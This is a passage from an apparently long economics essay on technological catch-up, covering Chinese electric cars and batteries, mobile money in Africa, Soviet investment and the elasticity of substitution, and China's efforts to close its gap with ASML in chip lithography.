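To find out how much the partnerships contributed, Bai and colleagues checked whether Chinese firms picked up their own partner's strengths. BMW's joint venture, for example, made cars with strong engines, and Toyota's made cars that used little fuel. The Chinese partners' own models tended to share these strengths. The researchers attributed 8.3% of the partnered firms' improvement to the ownership tie.

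That figure leaves out the know-how that spread from the joint ventures to the rest of the industry. Workers who changed jobs and suppliers who served several carmakers passed it on, including to firms without a foreign partner. So although the study shows that a formal partnership added little, the presence of foreign carmakers may have added much more.

Chinese models had 65% more faults than joint-venture models in 2001 and 33% more in 2014. If the gap had kept shrinking by the same number of percentage points each year, it would have closed around 2027. The East is Read's *When China’s Industrial Policy Works — and When It Doesn’t* attributes the slow progress to poorly coordinated policy, and contrasts it with high-speed rail, where a single agency coordinated policy and China caught up quickly.

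The firms with the best access to foreign petrol technology did not lead China's move to electric cars. According to Lu and Ma's *How Local China Built the EV Boom*, central rules and entrenched state firms kept most local governments out of the profitable joint ventures with foreign carmakers, so these governments allied with private carmakers instead. *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits recent progress mainly to independent private firms such as BYD, Geely and NIO.

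### From marginal to leading

China made electric cars a research priority in 2001 and began subsidising buyers in 2009. From then until mid-2012, electric cars made up less than 0.01% of new cars sold there. China became the largest market for them in 2015, but even in 2020 only about one new car in twenty was electric. In November 2020, CSIS's *The Coming NEV War?* called the enthusiasm for the industry "a bit premature".

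The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, reports the later figures in several publications, including *Global EV Outlook 2026* and *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026). The IEA counts plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine, as electric. The production shares for 2024 come from the American Security Project's *Charging Ahead* (2025).

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
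|---|---|---|---|
| China's share of world electric car production | 70% | nearly 75% | – |
| China's share of world production of electric car batteries | almost 80% | over 80% | – |
| Electric cars exported from China | about 1.25 million | over 2.5 million | almost as many as in all of 2025 |
| Electric share of China's car exports | about 20% | over 35% | over 45% |
| Electric share of new cars sold in China | almost half | almost 55% | over 60% (forecast for the full year) |

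BYD passed Tesla as the world's largest seller of electric vehicles in 2024, fifteen years after China first subsidized buyers. Counting only from 2020, when sales took off, would make the rise look far quicker than it was.

The export figures somewhat overstate foreign demand. Total car sales in China fell by over 20% in the first half of 2026, and manufacturers sent more cars abroad. Over the previous 18 months, China's electric car exports exceeded registered sales abroad by more than a million. Foreign firms also made most of the early exports. In 2021, when Tesla was exporting from the Shanghai factory it had built in under a year, Chinese manufacturers made less than two fifths of the Chinese-built electric cars sold abroad. Their share had risen to four fifths by 2025.

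### Why the established carmakers were slow

Mazzocco (2023) told an American government commission that many established carmakers dismissed electric cars until recently. According to the IEA, firms that mainly make combustion cars still have about 98% of combustion sales but only about 55% of electric sales. Toyota and Hyundai own the largest car plants in Southeast Asia that can make electric models. These plants can build 1.2 million cars a year, but they produced fewer than 2,500 electric cars in 2025.

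This reluctance fits the model, but the model may be wrong to attribute it to high wages. Established truck makers in China face much the same wages as new ones, yet the five largest makers of conventional trucks, which have nearly 90% of the overall truck market, sell less than half of the electric trucks. Firms that make no combustion trucks sell almost 30%. Another explanation is what economists call the replacement effect. An established firm's new product takes sales from its old one, so the firm gains less from it than a newcomer would.

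But newcomers don't always win. In the European Union, established firms still sell two thirds of electric trucks, and several American and European start-ups, including Nikola and Arrival, have gone bankrupt.

Low costs can't explain the timing either. IEA's *What Next for the Global Car Industry* (2025) estimates that a battery car costs over 30% less to make in China than in advanced economies, but it finds a similar gap for conventional cars, where Chinese firms still trailed. The value of the incumbents' experience probably changed more than relative costs did. A battery car has no engine to perfect, and CSIS reports that this lowered the technical barrier enough for start-ups from the computer industry to enter. The electronics firm Xiaomi launched its first car in March 2024, soon after news that Apple had shelved a similar project.

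### Batteries and subsidies

Electric cars still need good batteries, and China was a latecomer to those too, behind Japan and South Korea, but it had experience making them for electronics. BYD made mobile phone batteries before it made cars, and the founder of CATL, now the largest battery maker, had previously run a company that made batteries for consumer electronics. The Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *Small and Electric* (2025) lists both the battery supply chain and the electronics sector among the sources of China's advantage.

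Experience matters a lot in battery making, because engineers have to tune hundreds of settings and tiny impurities can ruin a batch. When Tesla and Panasonic opened a plant in Nevada in 2017, it scrapped 80% to 90% of its output, and they needed years to get this down to 15%. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each doubling of a firm's experience cut its costs by 7.5%, or by 9.2% in another version of the study. At the lower rate, a firm that has made a thousand times as many batteries as another would have costs about 54% lower from experience alone.

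Battery makers keep their costs secret, so Barwick and colleagues inferred them from car prices. They calculated that learning in battery production explained about 36% of the fall in battery costs between 2013 and 2020, and industry-wide technical progress about 40%. A latecomer could benefit from much of the industry's progress without contributing to it, but it had to gain its own production experience.

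China helped its firms get that experience. From 2016 to 2019 it subsidised only cars whose batteries came from approved domestic makers. This moved production away from Japanese and South Korean firms, which were more efficient at the time, and raised prices for Chinese buyers. But batteries from BYD and CATL then got cheaper faster than those from Panasonic and Samsung, according to SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a Stanford research brief. Barwick and colleagues estimate that the same rule would have cost China more than it gained if it had come five years later, when there was less left to learn. China therefore caught up in batteries by protecting its firms while they learned an existing technology, rather than by skipping one.

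China's total subsidy for electric vehicles is uncertain. CSIS estimates it at $230.9 billion from 2009 to 2023, not counting cheap land and loans. But using the tax authority's figure for one large tax break would cut the 2023 estimate from $45.3 billion to $22.9 billion.

Current subsidies to buyers don't explain China's lead. Deese, Sidner and colleagues (2025), in *Global Clean Investment Monitor*, compared national subsidies per electric car, adding local ones for China:

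| Average purchase subsidy per electric car | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | $9,800 | $1,500 |
| Europe | $8,500 | $6,500 |
| United States | $6,900 | $6,400 |

Early support probably mattered more, because subsidies raise sales, and manufacturers gain experience that lowers prices. In simulations by Barwick and colleagues for 2013 to 2020, subsidies around the world raised electric car sales by 30% if battery makers learned nothing from production. With both subsidies and learning, sales were 170% higher than with neither. China also gave manufacturers $72.8 billion from 2018 to 2024, while the United States gave $13 billion, nearly all of it after 2022.

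Established carmakers are now learning from the latecomers. The IEA reports that carmakers increasingly use joint ventures to gain battery expertise. In 2025, China restricted exports of some battery technology. The United States has kept Chinese cars out with a tariff that reached 102.5% in 2024, but 69% of the lithium-ion batteries it imported that year came from China.

### Mobile phones and mobile money

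Sub-Saharan Africa never had more than about two landlines per 100 people. Mobile subscriptions rose from about two per 100 people in 2000 to about 45 in 2010 and more than 80 in 2020, according to World Bank figures. The share of people with a phone is lower, because many use several SIM cards. One mast can serve thousands of customers without a wire to each house, so the region avoided most of the cost of a landline network.

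The leapfrogging model fits phones poorly. Rich countries adopted mobile phones first, because a mobile phone is useful even to someone with a good landline. African countries imported most of their handsets and network equipment and did not overtake other countries in making them.

Mobile money is a better example. In 2007 the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, a service for sending money by text message. A customer gives cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, who credits the customer's phone account. The customer sends the money to another phone, and the recipient collects cash from a nearby agent. Americans and Europeans already had bank accounts and cards, so they had less reason to want such a service. By 2014, 96% of Kenyan households had at least one member who used mobile money. In World Bank surveys, the share of adults in sub-Saharan Africa with a mobile money account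 rose from 12% in 2014 to 33% in 2021.

Jack and Suri's *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs* (2014) found that when Kenyan households suffered a setback such as illness or a lost job, those without M-Pesa cut their consumption by 7% on average. Users hardly cut theirs, because friends and relatives could send help cheaply. *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (2016), by the same economists, compared places that had gained many agents early on with places that had gained few, and estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenya's total, out of poverty.

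Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019) disputed this result in *Is Fin-Tech the New Panacea for Poverty Alleviation and Local Development?* They argued that the study overlooked growing household debt, profits that went to foreign shareholders, and small businesses that failed or took customers from others. Agents also chose where to open, so some places that gained many agents might have grown anyway.

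Batista and Vicente (2023), in *Is Mobile Money Changing Rural Africa?*, avoid that last problem with an experiment that introduced mobile money in randomly chosen rural areas of Mozambique. Households there coped better with setbacks, as in Kenya, but more people moved away and farms received less investment. The evidence that mobile money helps people cope with setbacks is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes an area more productive.

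### What phones could not replace

M-Pesa depends on older institutions. Agents need cash, banks hold the money that customers pay in, and the central bank has to allow the service. Nigeria's central bank kept phone companies from running such services for years, and mobile money spread slowly there.

Electricity was harder to do without. About half the people in sub-Saharan Africa, some 600 million, still had none in the early 2020s. Someone without power at home can charge a phone at a kiosk or from a small solar panel, but a cold store or a textile mill needs a reliable supply. Roads are also hard to do without. A farmer can phone the city to ask the price of maize, but still needs a lorry and a passable road to get it there. A 2010 World Bank study estimated that only about a third of rural Africans lived within two kilometres of a road usable all year.

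Manufacturing remains only about a tenth of the region's output. Diao, Ellis, McMillan and Rodrik (2021), in *Africa's Manufacturing Puzzle*, found that large factories in Tanzania and Ethiopia had become more productive but hired few people, while small firms hired more without becoming much more productive. They suggested that the large factories used imported machinery designed for rich countries, where labour is expensive. Importing the latest technology can therefore make a factory more productive while doing little for the wider economy.

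### When old capital is a burden

A profitable old plant can delay its owner's move to a new technology. Suppose a carmaker can produce a petrol car for $15,000 in a plant it has already paid for, or an electric car for $17,000 including the cost of a new plant. It keeps making petrol cars. A newcomer would have to build either plant, which might raise the cost of its petrol car to $19,000, so it chooses electric. The incumbent's choice is sensible at first, but the newcomer gains experience making electric cars. The old plant becomes a burden if that experience then makes electric cars much cheaper and the incumbent can't buy or quickly acquire the same skill.

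Much old capital keeps its value when the technology changes. Electric cars use the same roads as petrol cars, and their makers still need steelworks, ports and a power grid. China had been building all of these for decades. Mobile phones spread in many African countries that had not, because the phones needed little of this older capital.

If a new technology makes half of the incumbent's capital irrelevant, the incumbent's lead halves. With the incumbent growing at 3% a year, the closing-time formula gives a saving of about ten years for a latecomer growing at 10%, but only about one year for a latecomer that doubles every year. If nine tenths of the capital becomes irrelevant, the first latecomer saves 33 years and the second saves three and a half.

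An automated industry might do without offices, canteens and car parks, but it would still need mines and power stations. If new power stations took five years to build, a fast-growing latecomer could lose more time waiting for them than it had saved by skipping everything else.

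## The Soviet economy: heavy investment with a limited workforce

The Soviet Union is the clearest case of a latecomer that tried to catch up mainly by accumulating capital. Growth rates in Allen (2001), *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, imply that its capital stock grew about fifteenfold between 1950 and 1985, while hours worked rose by about 60%. Output grew a little over fourfold, and economists still disagree about why it grew so much less than capital.

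### From a fifth of American income to a third

In 1928, when the first Five-Year Plan began, 87% of Soviet workers were in farming, which produced less than half of the country's output. The government raised investment from 8% of output that year to over 20% by the mid-1930s and about 35% by the 1980s. It also raised the share of machinery and construction that went back into the industries producing them, from 7% in the 1920s to 23% by the mid-1930s. In Allen's simulations, this increase alone raised the 1939 capital stock by 59%. The actual stock outside farming grew from 136 to 345 billion roubles between 1928 and 1939, doubling about every eight years.

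The government also forced peasants into collective farms, and millions died in the famine that followed. Allen estimates that collectivisation added only 8% to the 1939 capital stock. *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2024) describes later simulations that are less favourable to Stalin's whole programme. In these, farm and factory productivity fell below its trend under the tsars, and output was no higher than if that trend had continued.

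Allen's figures show when growth slowed. "Efficiency" again means output from a given amount of labour and capital, here with land included.

| Average growth a year | Output | Hours worked | Capital | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–40 | 5.8% | 3.3% | 9.0% | 1.7% |
| 1950–60 | 5.7% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 1.6% |
| 1960–70 | 5.2% | 1.7% | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| 1970–75 | 3.7% | 1.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| 1975–80 | 2.6% | 1.2% | 6.8% | −0.4% |
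| 1980–85 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 6.3% | −0.5% |

According to Harrison's *Economic Growth and Slowdown* (2002), Soviet output per head was 20% of the American level in 1929, 36% in 1973 and 32% in 1989. From 1929 to 1973 it grew about 1.3 percentage points a year faster than America's. Even if that had continued, the Soviet Union would have needed more than 75 years after 1973 to catch up.

All these figures are disputed. Harrison lists estimates of Soviet income per head in the 1980s ranging from 12% to 57% of the American level. *Russia and the Soviet Union Then and Now* (Fischer 1994) compares three estimates of output growth from 1928 to 1985: about sixfold according to the Russian economist Grigorii Khanin, elevenfold according to the standard Western estimates, and more than a hundredfold according to the Soviet government. Official statisticians often counted higher prices as better quality,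 and Soviet managers, like China's, had reasons to exaggerate.

All three series show a large slowdown after the 1950s. But Khanin also estimated that capital grew by only 4.1% a year from 1960 to 1981, compared with 7.6% in the Western figures, and if he was right, there was less surplus capital to explain.

### When machines can't replace workers

Weitzman (1970) argued in *Soviet postwar economic growth and capital labor substitution* that Soviet industry was bad at using capital in place of labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which Weitzman estimated at 0.4. The elasticity is the percentage by which capital per worker rises when the value of one more worker, relative to one more machine, rises by 1%. If it is zero, production needs capital and labour in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers, and a second lorry without a second driver adds nothing.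 If it is 1, as in the usual version of the standard growth model, each 1% of extra capital adds the same percentage to output however much capital there already is.

A small example shows why this matters. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights on capital (K) and labour (L), output is

Y = 2 × K × L / (K + L)

Start with 100 units of each, which produce 100 units of output. Then keep doubling the capital while labour stays at 100:

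| Capital | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 0.75 | Output, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 133 | 139 | 141 |
| 400 | 160 | 185 | 200 |
| 800 | 178 | 237 | 283 |

In the second column, the first doubling raises output by a third and the last by only 11%. Output can never reach 200, however many machines the economy builds.

This could explain both the early success and the later slowdown. In 1928 the Soviet Union had many people with little useful work, so a new machine gave somebody a job. By the 1960s nearly everyone had a job. The share of first-shift factory jobs left unfilled rose from 1% in 1960 to 12% in 1985, and some new machines stood idle. Allen put Weitzman's estimate and the actual investment rates into a simple growth model. Starting from 1928, the model reproduced actual output per head in 1989 to within 10%.

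### How secure the estimate is

Weitzman estimated the elasticity by fitting a formula to past figures for output, capital and labour. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, did the same with data for 1950 to 1987 and got 0.37, with efficiency growing at a roughly constant rate.

Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, then found an error in Easterly and Fischer's study. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, explains that their equation made the level of technology jump at the start of each decade, when only its growth rate should have changed. Beare's correction raised the estimated elasticity to 0.75, with a much wider margin of error, and showed efficiency growth falling steeply over time. In *Reply to Brendan Beare* (2008), Easterly and Fischer accepted the criticism but still found a low elasticity with a modified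 model. The estimate also depends on the data used. Saul got 0.69 from the uncorrected equation by using different figures for output and labour.

These estimates are all below 1, but they differ widely. In the example, eight times as much capital raises output by 78% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 137% if it is 0.75.

More data of the same kind might not settle the question. Soviet capital grew faster than labour throughout the period, so diminishing returns and slowing technical progress would have had much the same effect on the figures. Fischer reports that Weitzman himself suggested in 1983 that the two could not be distinguished using the data.

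### Waste, weapons and weak innovation

Allen believes the low elasticity is an illusion. The method assumes that managers use capital and labour efficiently. If planners waste investment, capital grows without adding much output, and the formula treats this as poor substitution.

He blames two decisions. First, from the 1960s, planners moved money from building new factories to modernising old ones. In steel, they had built large, efficient plants on empty sites, but then turned to cramped old works, where extra capacity cost 55% more. From 1975 to 1985, the steel industry's capital grew by 55% and its output by 10%. Second, planners spent huge sums on mines and oil fields in Siberia as those further west ran down. Both problems were smaller in electricity generation, where output grew by 50% with 70% more capital. A nationwide labour shortage can't easily explain such a large difference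 between industries.

There is some evidence against Allen. A passage quoted on the blog Nintil puts the highest estimate of Soviet losses from misallocation at 10%. But such studies usually measure how well an economy uses its existing capital, so they may miss money spent on poor new projects.

Military spending rose from 12% of output in the late 1960s to 16% in the early 1980s. Allen calculates that investing the difference would have raised the investment share only from 36% to 40%. He thinks the loss of civilian scientists and engineers to military work did more harm. If this loss caused the whole fall in efficiency growth, it explains over half of the slowdown. That is probably an overestimate, since Easterly and Fischer found only modest evidence that defence spending slowed growth.

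Many specialists on the Soviet Union instead blamed weak innovation. Managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, and introducing a new process interrupted production. Managers had much the same incentives when growth was fast, but those incentives could have done more damage later. Ofer, in *Soviet Economic Growth*, points out that it became harder to borrow Western technology cheaply, and that central planning became harder as the economy grew more complex.

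Harrison applies Jánossy's reconstruction thesis to the Soviet Union and argues that much of its growth in the 1950s was recovery from the war. This would explain why growth slowed in the 1960s, but not why output per head nearly stopped growing after 1973.

The shortage of workers was real, but planning helped create it. Factories kept more staff than they needed in case their targets went up. In 1967 the government let the Shchekino chemical works cut its staff and share the saved wages among those who stayed. Within three years it had about 15% fewer workers, and output per worker had more than doubled. The authorities then took back much of the benefit, and by the early 1980s the plant was in trouble. Farms still employed a fifth of all workers in 1980. The country had people who could have run the idle machines, but its planners were bad at moving workers to where they were needed.

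### Krugman's comparison with East Asia

In *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994), the economist Paul Krugman argued that East Asia's boom, like the Soviet one, came mainly from adding workers and capital, with little gain in efficiency, and that diminishing returns would slow it too. His main example was Singapore, where between 1966 and 1990 the share of people with jobs rose from 27% to 51% and investment rose from 11% of output to over 40%, shares that could not double again.

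Krugman had predicted a gradual slowdown in East Asia, not the financial crisis that hit the region in 1997. The slowdown did come, with South Korea's growth falling from around 8% a year in the early 1990s to around 2% in the 2020s. But South Korea and Taiwan became rich first, and Singapore's output per head is now above America's after adjusting for prices, although foreign firms earn a large part of it. The comparison with the Soviet Union made East Asia's prospects look worse than they were.

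Japan shows that heavy investment alone doesn't lead to stagnation. In 1950 its output per head was about a third lower than the Soviet Union's. Both countries then raised investment to more than a third of output, and by 1989 Japan's output per head was two and a half times as high. Easterly and Fischer found that capital rose no faster relative to output in the Soviet Union than in Japan or South Korea. They attribute the difference in growth to the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which was lower in the Soviet Union than in market economies, where it seems to be about 1 or higher.

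Harrison puts more weight on trade, which exposed East Asian firms to foreign ideas and competition. Soviet factories bought some Western machines, but Weitzman (1979), in *Technology Transfer to the USSR*, found no evidence that these added more to output than other capital between 1960 and 1975. The effect may have been too small to detect, but the result suggests Soviet industry did not make especially good use of borrowed technology.

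### If an economy could build its workers

If machines could do every job, an economy could manufacture labour as well as capital. In the example, raising both from 100 to 200 would double output to 200. Raising both to 800 would increase output to 800, compared with 178 if labour stayed at 100. The elasticity of substitution would no longer matter, because the economy wouldn't have to substitute capital for labour.

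This also changes how much investment can achieve. Suppose that one unit of output buys one unit of capital or one robot, that 5% of both wear out each year, and that the economy invests 30% of its output:

| | Investing 30% of output | Investing 60% of output |
|---|---|---|
| Labour fixed at 100 | Output levels off at 183 | Output levels off at 192 |
| Labour built along with capital | Output grows 10% a year | Output grows 25% a year |

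With a fixed workforce, capital grows until all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines. Doubling the investment share then raises output by only 5%. If an economy can also build its workers, the Soviet strategy of very high investment would work far better. In such an economy, 200 units of capital and labour might produce 100 units of output. It reinvests 30 and loses 10 to wear, so the stock grows by 10%, whatever its size. These percentages are only illustrative, since the real rate depends on the cost of making machines and robots.

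An economy that can build its own workers avoids the diminishing returns that come from a shortage of labour, but not those that come from limited land and natural resources. Between 1975 and 1985, the Soviet coal industry increased its capital by 62% and its workforce by a quarter, but its output rose by only 4%, as mining moved from Ukraine to costlier deposits in Siberia. In iron mining, miners went from removing five tons of rock for each ton of usable ore to removing eight in five years. An automated economy would face the same problem if it doubled its machines and robots but had to supply them from poorer mines.

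More workers would not correct bad allocation either. Soviet managers hoarded staff because the plan rewarded them for it, and they would have hoarded robots under the same rules.

Without new technology, an economy that doubles its capital and labour only makes twice as much of the same goods. When the Soviet Union built its gas pipelines in the 1970s and 1980s, it imported nearly all the wide pipe, and its main compressor factory never managed to make a reliable 25-megawatt model. More welders and fitters would not have solved that design problem, but AI systems that could do the work of engineers might have, if the planners had assigned them to compressors instead of weapons.

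## Chip lithography in China: a lead that money has been slow to close

China has had trouble with the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, much as the Soviet Union did with gas compressors. China has money, thousands of engineers and a huge home market. But only one company in the world, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

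### Printing with light

A lithography machine projects a shrunken image of a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Gases then etch the pattern into the material under the coating. Chipmakers repeat this cycle for every layer of a chip. Finishing a wafer can take up to six months, according to the *Strategic report* in ASML's 2025 annual report.

The size of the smallest feature a machine can print is

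CD = k1 × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus it, and k1 depends on how well the chipmaker has tuned the process. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines, use light of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to raise NA to about 1.35. They can print features of about 38 nanometres in one exposure.

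Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The standard EUV machine prints features of 13 nanometres with a numerical aperture of only 0.33, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*.

A chipmaker without EUV can still print fine patterns by putting a single layer through several cycles of DUV exposure. According to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine*, one EUV exposure can replace three or four of these cycles on a "7-nanometre" chip, and a "5-nanometre" chip might need as many as 100 steps without EUV. (These names are trade labels for chip generations, not measurements.) Every extra cycle takes time and can ruin chips. If each cycle leaves 99% of the chips undamaged, about 90% survive ten cycles but only about 67% survive forty.

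### How long ASML took

Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. To produce the light, a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turns them into plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history on ASML's website, gives the main dates.

| Year | ASML's progress |
|---|---|
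| 1997 | Starts its EUV programme |
| 2006 | Ships prototypes to two research centres |
| 2008 | One of the centres makes the first full-field test chips |
| 2010 | Ships a pre-production machine to Samsung |
| 2013 | Ships the first production model |
| 2018 | Light source reaches 250 watts, enough for volume production |
| 2019 | Samsung sells the first phones with chips made using EUV |

ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. Jos Benschop, who started the programme, predicted volume production by 2006 and later admitted that he was off by 13 years. The light source caused much of the delay. It produced one watt in 2010, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*, and 250 watts in 2018, which means its power doubled about once a year.

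ASML also relied heavily on outside research and money. Japanese researchers projected the first EUV images in the 1980s, and American national laboratories did much of the early research. Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC helped pay for development from 2012, and in 2013 ASML bought Cymer, the American firm that was developing the light source.

In 2025 ASML had 5,100 suppliers, and about 80% of its bill of materials came from outside the company. The German firm Trumpf makes the lasers. Another German firm, Zeiss, is the only supplier of the optics, and ASML bought €4.4 billion of goods from it in 2025, according to longform.social. A rival would therefore need equivalent suppliers of lasers and optics, and customers willing to wait for years. Japan's Nikon and Canon still compete with ASML in DUV machines, but neither has brought an EUV machine to market.

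### What China can still buy

The Chinese state set up national chip funds in 2014, 2019 and 2024, totaling nearly 690 billion yuan (over $90 billion), for all kinds of chipmaking. ASML's sales figures imply that customers in China paid the company about €9.5 billion in 2025, more than it spent on EUV research in 17 years.

In 2018 the United States began pressing the Dutch government to block EUV sales to China, and in 2022 it imposed much wider controls on chipmaking equipment. ASML now needs export licences for EUV machines and some immersion DUV machines. The DUV machines it still sells to China use a 2015 design, and the company has developed eight generations since, according to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet.

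Chinese chipmakers have bought these older machines in bulk. *ASML* (2026), an article on the small Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, puts their spending on DUV machines in 2024 and 2025 at about $13 billion and their stockpile at more than 300.

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has done more with DUV than many people expected. In 2023 it was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones, about five years after TSMC began volume production of such chips. By late 2025 it was making a chip that the analysis firm TechInsights classed as 5-nanometre, again about five years after TSMC, though its circuits were less densely packed than TSMC's.

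SMIC can make these generations of chips, but not cheaply. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that it charged 40% to 50% more for them than TSMC and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. If both figures apply to whole wafers, a working chip from SMIC cost the buyer more than four times as much. A year later the newspaper reported that the yield of Huawei's main AI chip had roughly doubled in a year, to close to 40%. These figures came from unnamed sources and are now old, but they suggest that yields were improving quickly from a low level.

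### China's own machines

China has also started making immersion DUV machines on a small scale, as Li (2026) reported in July in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts production at five machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML. Chinese firms are much stronger in equipment for other chipmaking steps, such as etching.

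Even the DUV machine may not be entirely Chinese. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the model SMIC is testing has Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

The EUV effort is at an earlier stage. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a secret laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. Former ASML engineers built it, partly with components from old ASML machines and restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. By December 2025 it was producing EUV light but had made no working chips, and James reported the same in August 2026. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030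 is more realistic.

Commercial production may come years after the first working chips. ASML's customers needed 11 years after the first test chips to get EUV-made chips into phones. If China makes its first EUV-made chips between 2028 and 2030 and then takes as long, commercial production would start around 2040. China should be able to go faster, because ASML has already shown which approach works.

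In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source of just over 15 watts, with 90% Chinese components. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the firm expects to commercialise it in three to five years. The estimate is plausible for power alone, since going from 15 to 250 watts would take about four years at ASML's pace. But the source also has to run reliably for long periods, and it is only one part of a lithography machine. ASML had already demonstrated a 1,000-watt source in April 2025.

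### Estimates of the lag

In November 2026, Fouquet said that China's advanced chip technology was 10 to 15 years behind because it lacked EUV. The head of Zeiss put the lag in EUV machines at about 15 years (Rahmoune, 2026, *Machine EUV : la Chine aurait encore 15 ans de retard*). South Korean specialists interviewed by Jo doubted that China could develop a viable machine within a decade (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

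Most of the people giving estimates have an interest in the answer. ASML and Zeiss want to keep selling older equipment to China, and a long lag makes those sales look harmless. Chinese developers have an incentive to make the lag look short. Ahn Jin-ho, one of the Korean specialists, suspects that prototype announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. His colleague Kim Hyung-joon adds that the announcements help attract funding.

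The estimates also measure different things. SMIC's chips have appeared about five years after TSMC's, but at higher cost and with imported machines. The lag in making the machines is much longer.

ASML is still improving its technology, so a 15-year lag could take China more than 15 years to close. Samsung's lag in memory chips shrank by half a year each year. At that pace, China would take 20 to 30 years to close a lag of 10 to 15 years. To close it in 10 to 15 years, China would have to advance twice as fast as ASML.

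It would then have to build machines in quantity. 驱动之家's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026) reports that 314 EUV machines are running worldwide, none of them in mainland China. ASML expects to ship about 65 in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027. If it then kept shipping 80 a year and few machines were retired, about 800 would already be installed when a Chinese firm that started selling at the end of 2032 sold its first machine.

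### What better reasoning could speed up

An AI that was excellent at physics and engineering could remove some of China's difficulties faster than others.

Advanced AI would help most with design and analysis. ASML says AI could cut a simulation of gas flow in one part of the light source from 24 hours to seconds, which would let engineers try far more designs. A latecomer that could read and connect all the patents, manuals and research papers would also get more use out of them.

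Tacit knowledge is harder to get. Reuters' sources said copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without its former staff. ASML reports that engineers with the right expertise are scarce, that other industries rarely have them, and that they take longer to train as the machines grow more complex. In Shenzhen, about 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography parts while a camera films each desk. An AI could learn from these recordings, but they show only what people did with the parts available, not how Zeiss polishes a mirror.

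Slow physical tests also limit how fast a latecomer can catch up. Zeiss needs months to make an EUV mirror, and chipmakers may need months to find out how a process change affects finished chips. If perfecting a mirror took 30 rounds, each with two months of analysis and four months of making and measuring, the work would take 15 years. Instant analysis would reduce this to 10 years. If better reasoning also halved the number of rounds, it would take five. Testing several designs at once could save more time, but only for a latecomer with enough polishing and measuring equipment.

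The supplier network slows progress because its members depend on one another. A new machine also needs suitable masks, light-sensitive coatings and design software, and Hofman describes how results from each lead to changes in the others. Even after ASML shipped its pre-production machine, chipmakers needed one or two generations of chips to learn to use EUV fully.

In China, Huawei has taken on the job of coordinating this network. It invests in equipment suppliers and helps get their machines into factories. Suppliers had trouble finding chipmakers to test their machines, because a chipmaker loses output when it gives production time to an unproven machine. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that the effort needs thousands of vendors and customers to act together. AI could help plan that effort, but each supplier would still have to build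 and test its own parts.

Advanced AI can't issue export licences, but it might find ways to do without them. Chinese buyers already obtain parts through intermediaries and second-hand markets. Another approach is to make advanced chips without EUV machines. CNews' *Китай запускает производство чипов по норме 5 нм без EUV-машин* (2026) reports that a Chinese start-up plans to do this by 2029, using extremely thin "2D" materials to make 5-nanometre-class chips. The start-up hasn't yet shown that it can make them in volume.

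Being denied access also makes the other problems worse. Samsung could learn from its suppliers and working machines, while China's EUV engineers have to learn from salvaged parts and people willing to work under false names.

### Whether the controls backfired

The case for the controls is that they have kept the most advanced machines out of China for eight years. Reuters' sources, who had every reason to praise the Chinese effort, said the controls had slowed progress towards self-sufficiency and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Chinese AI developers have still built strong models with the chips they could get.

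Critics reply that the controls created a competitor. Fouquet says ASML held close to 100% of the Chinese market for nearly 30 years. Chinese chipmakers had little reason to help a domestic supplier improve a worse machine while they could buy the best ones. China's drive to recruit chip experts from abroad began in 2019, the year after Washington started pressing the Dutch. According to 观察者网's *阿斯麦CEO耍心机* (2026), Fouquet argues that cutting a country off completely makes it double or triple its own efforts, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, has made a similar argument.

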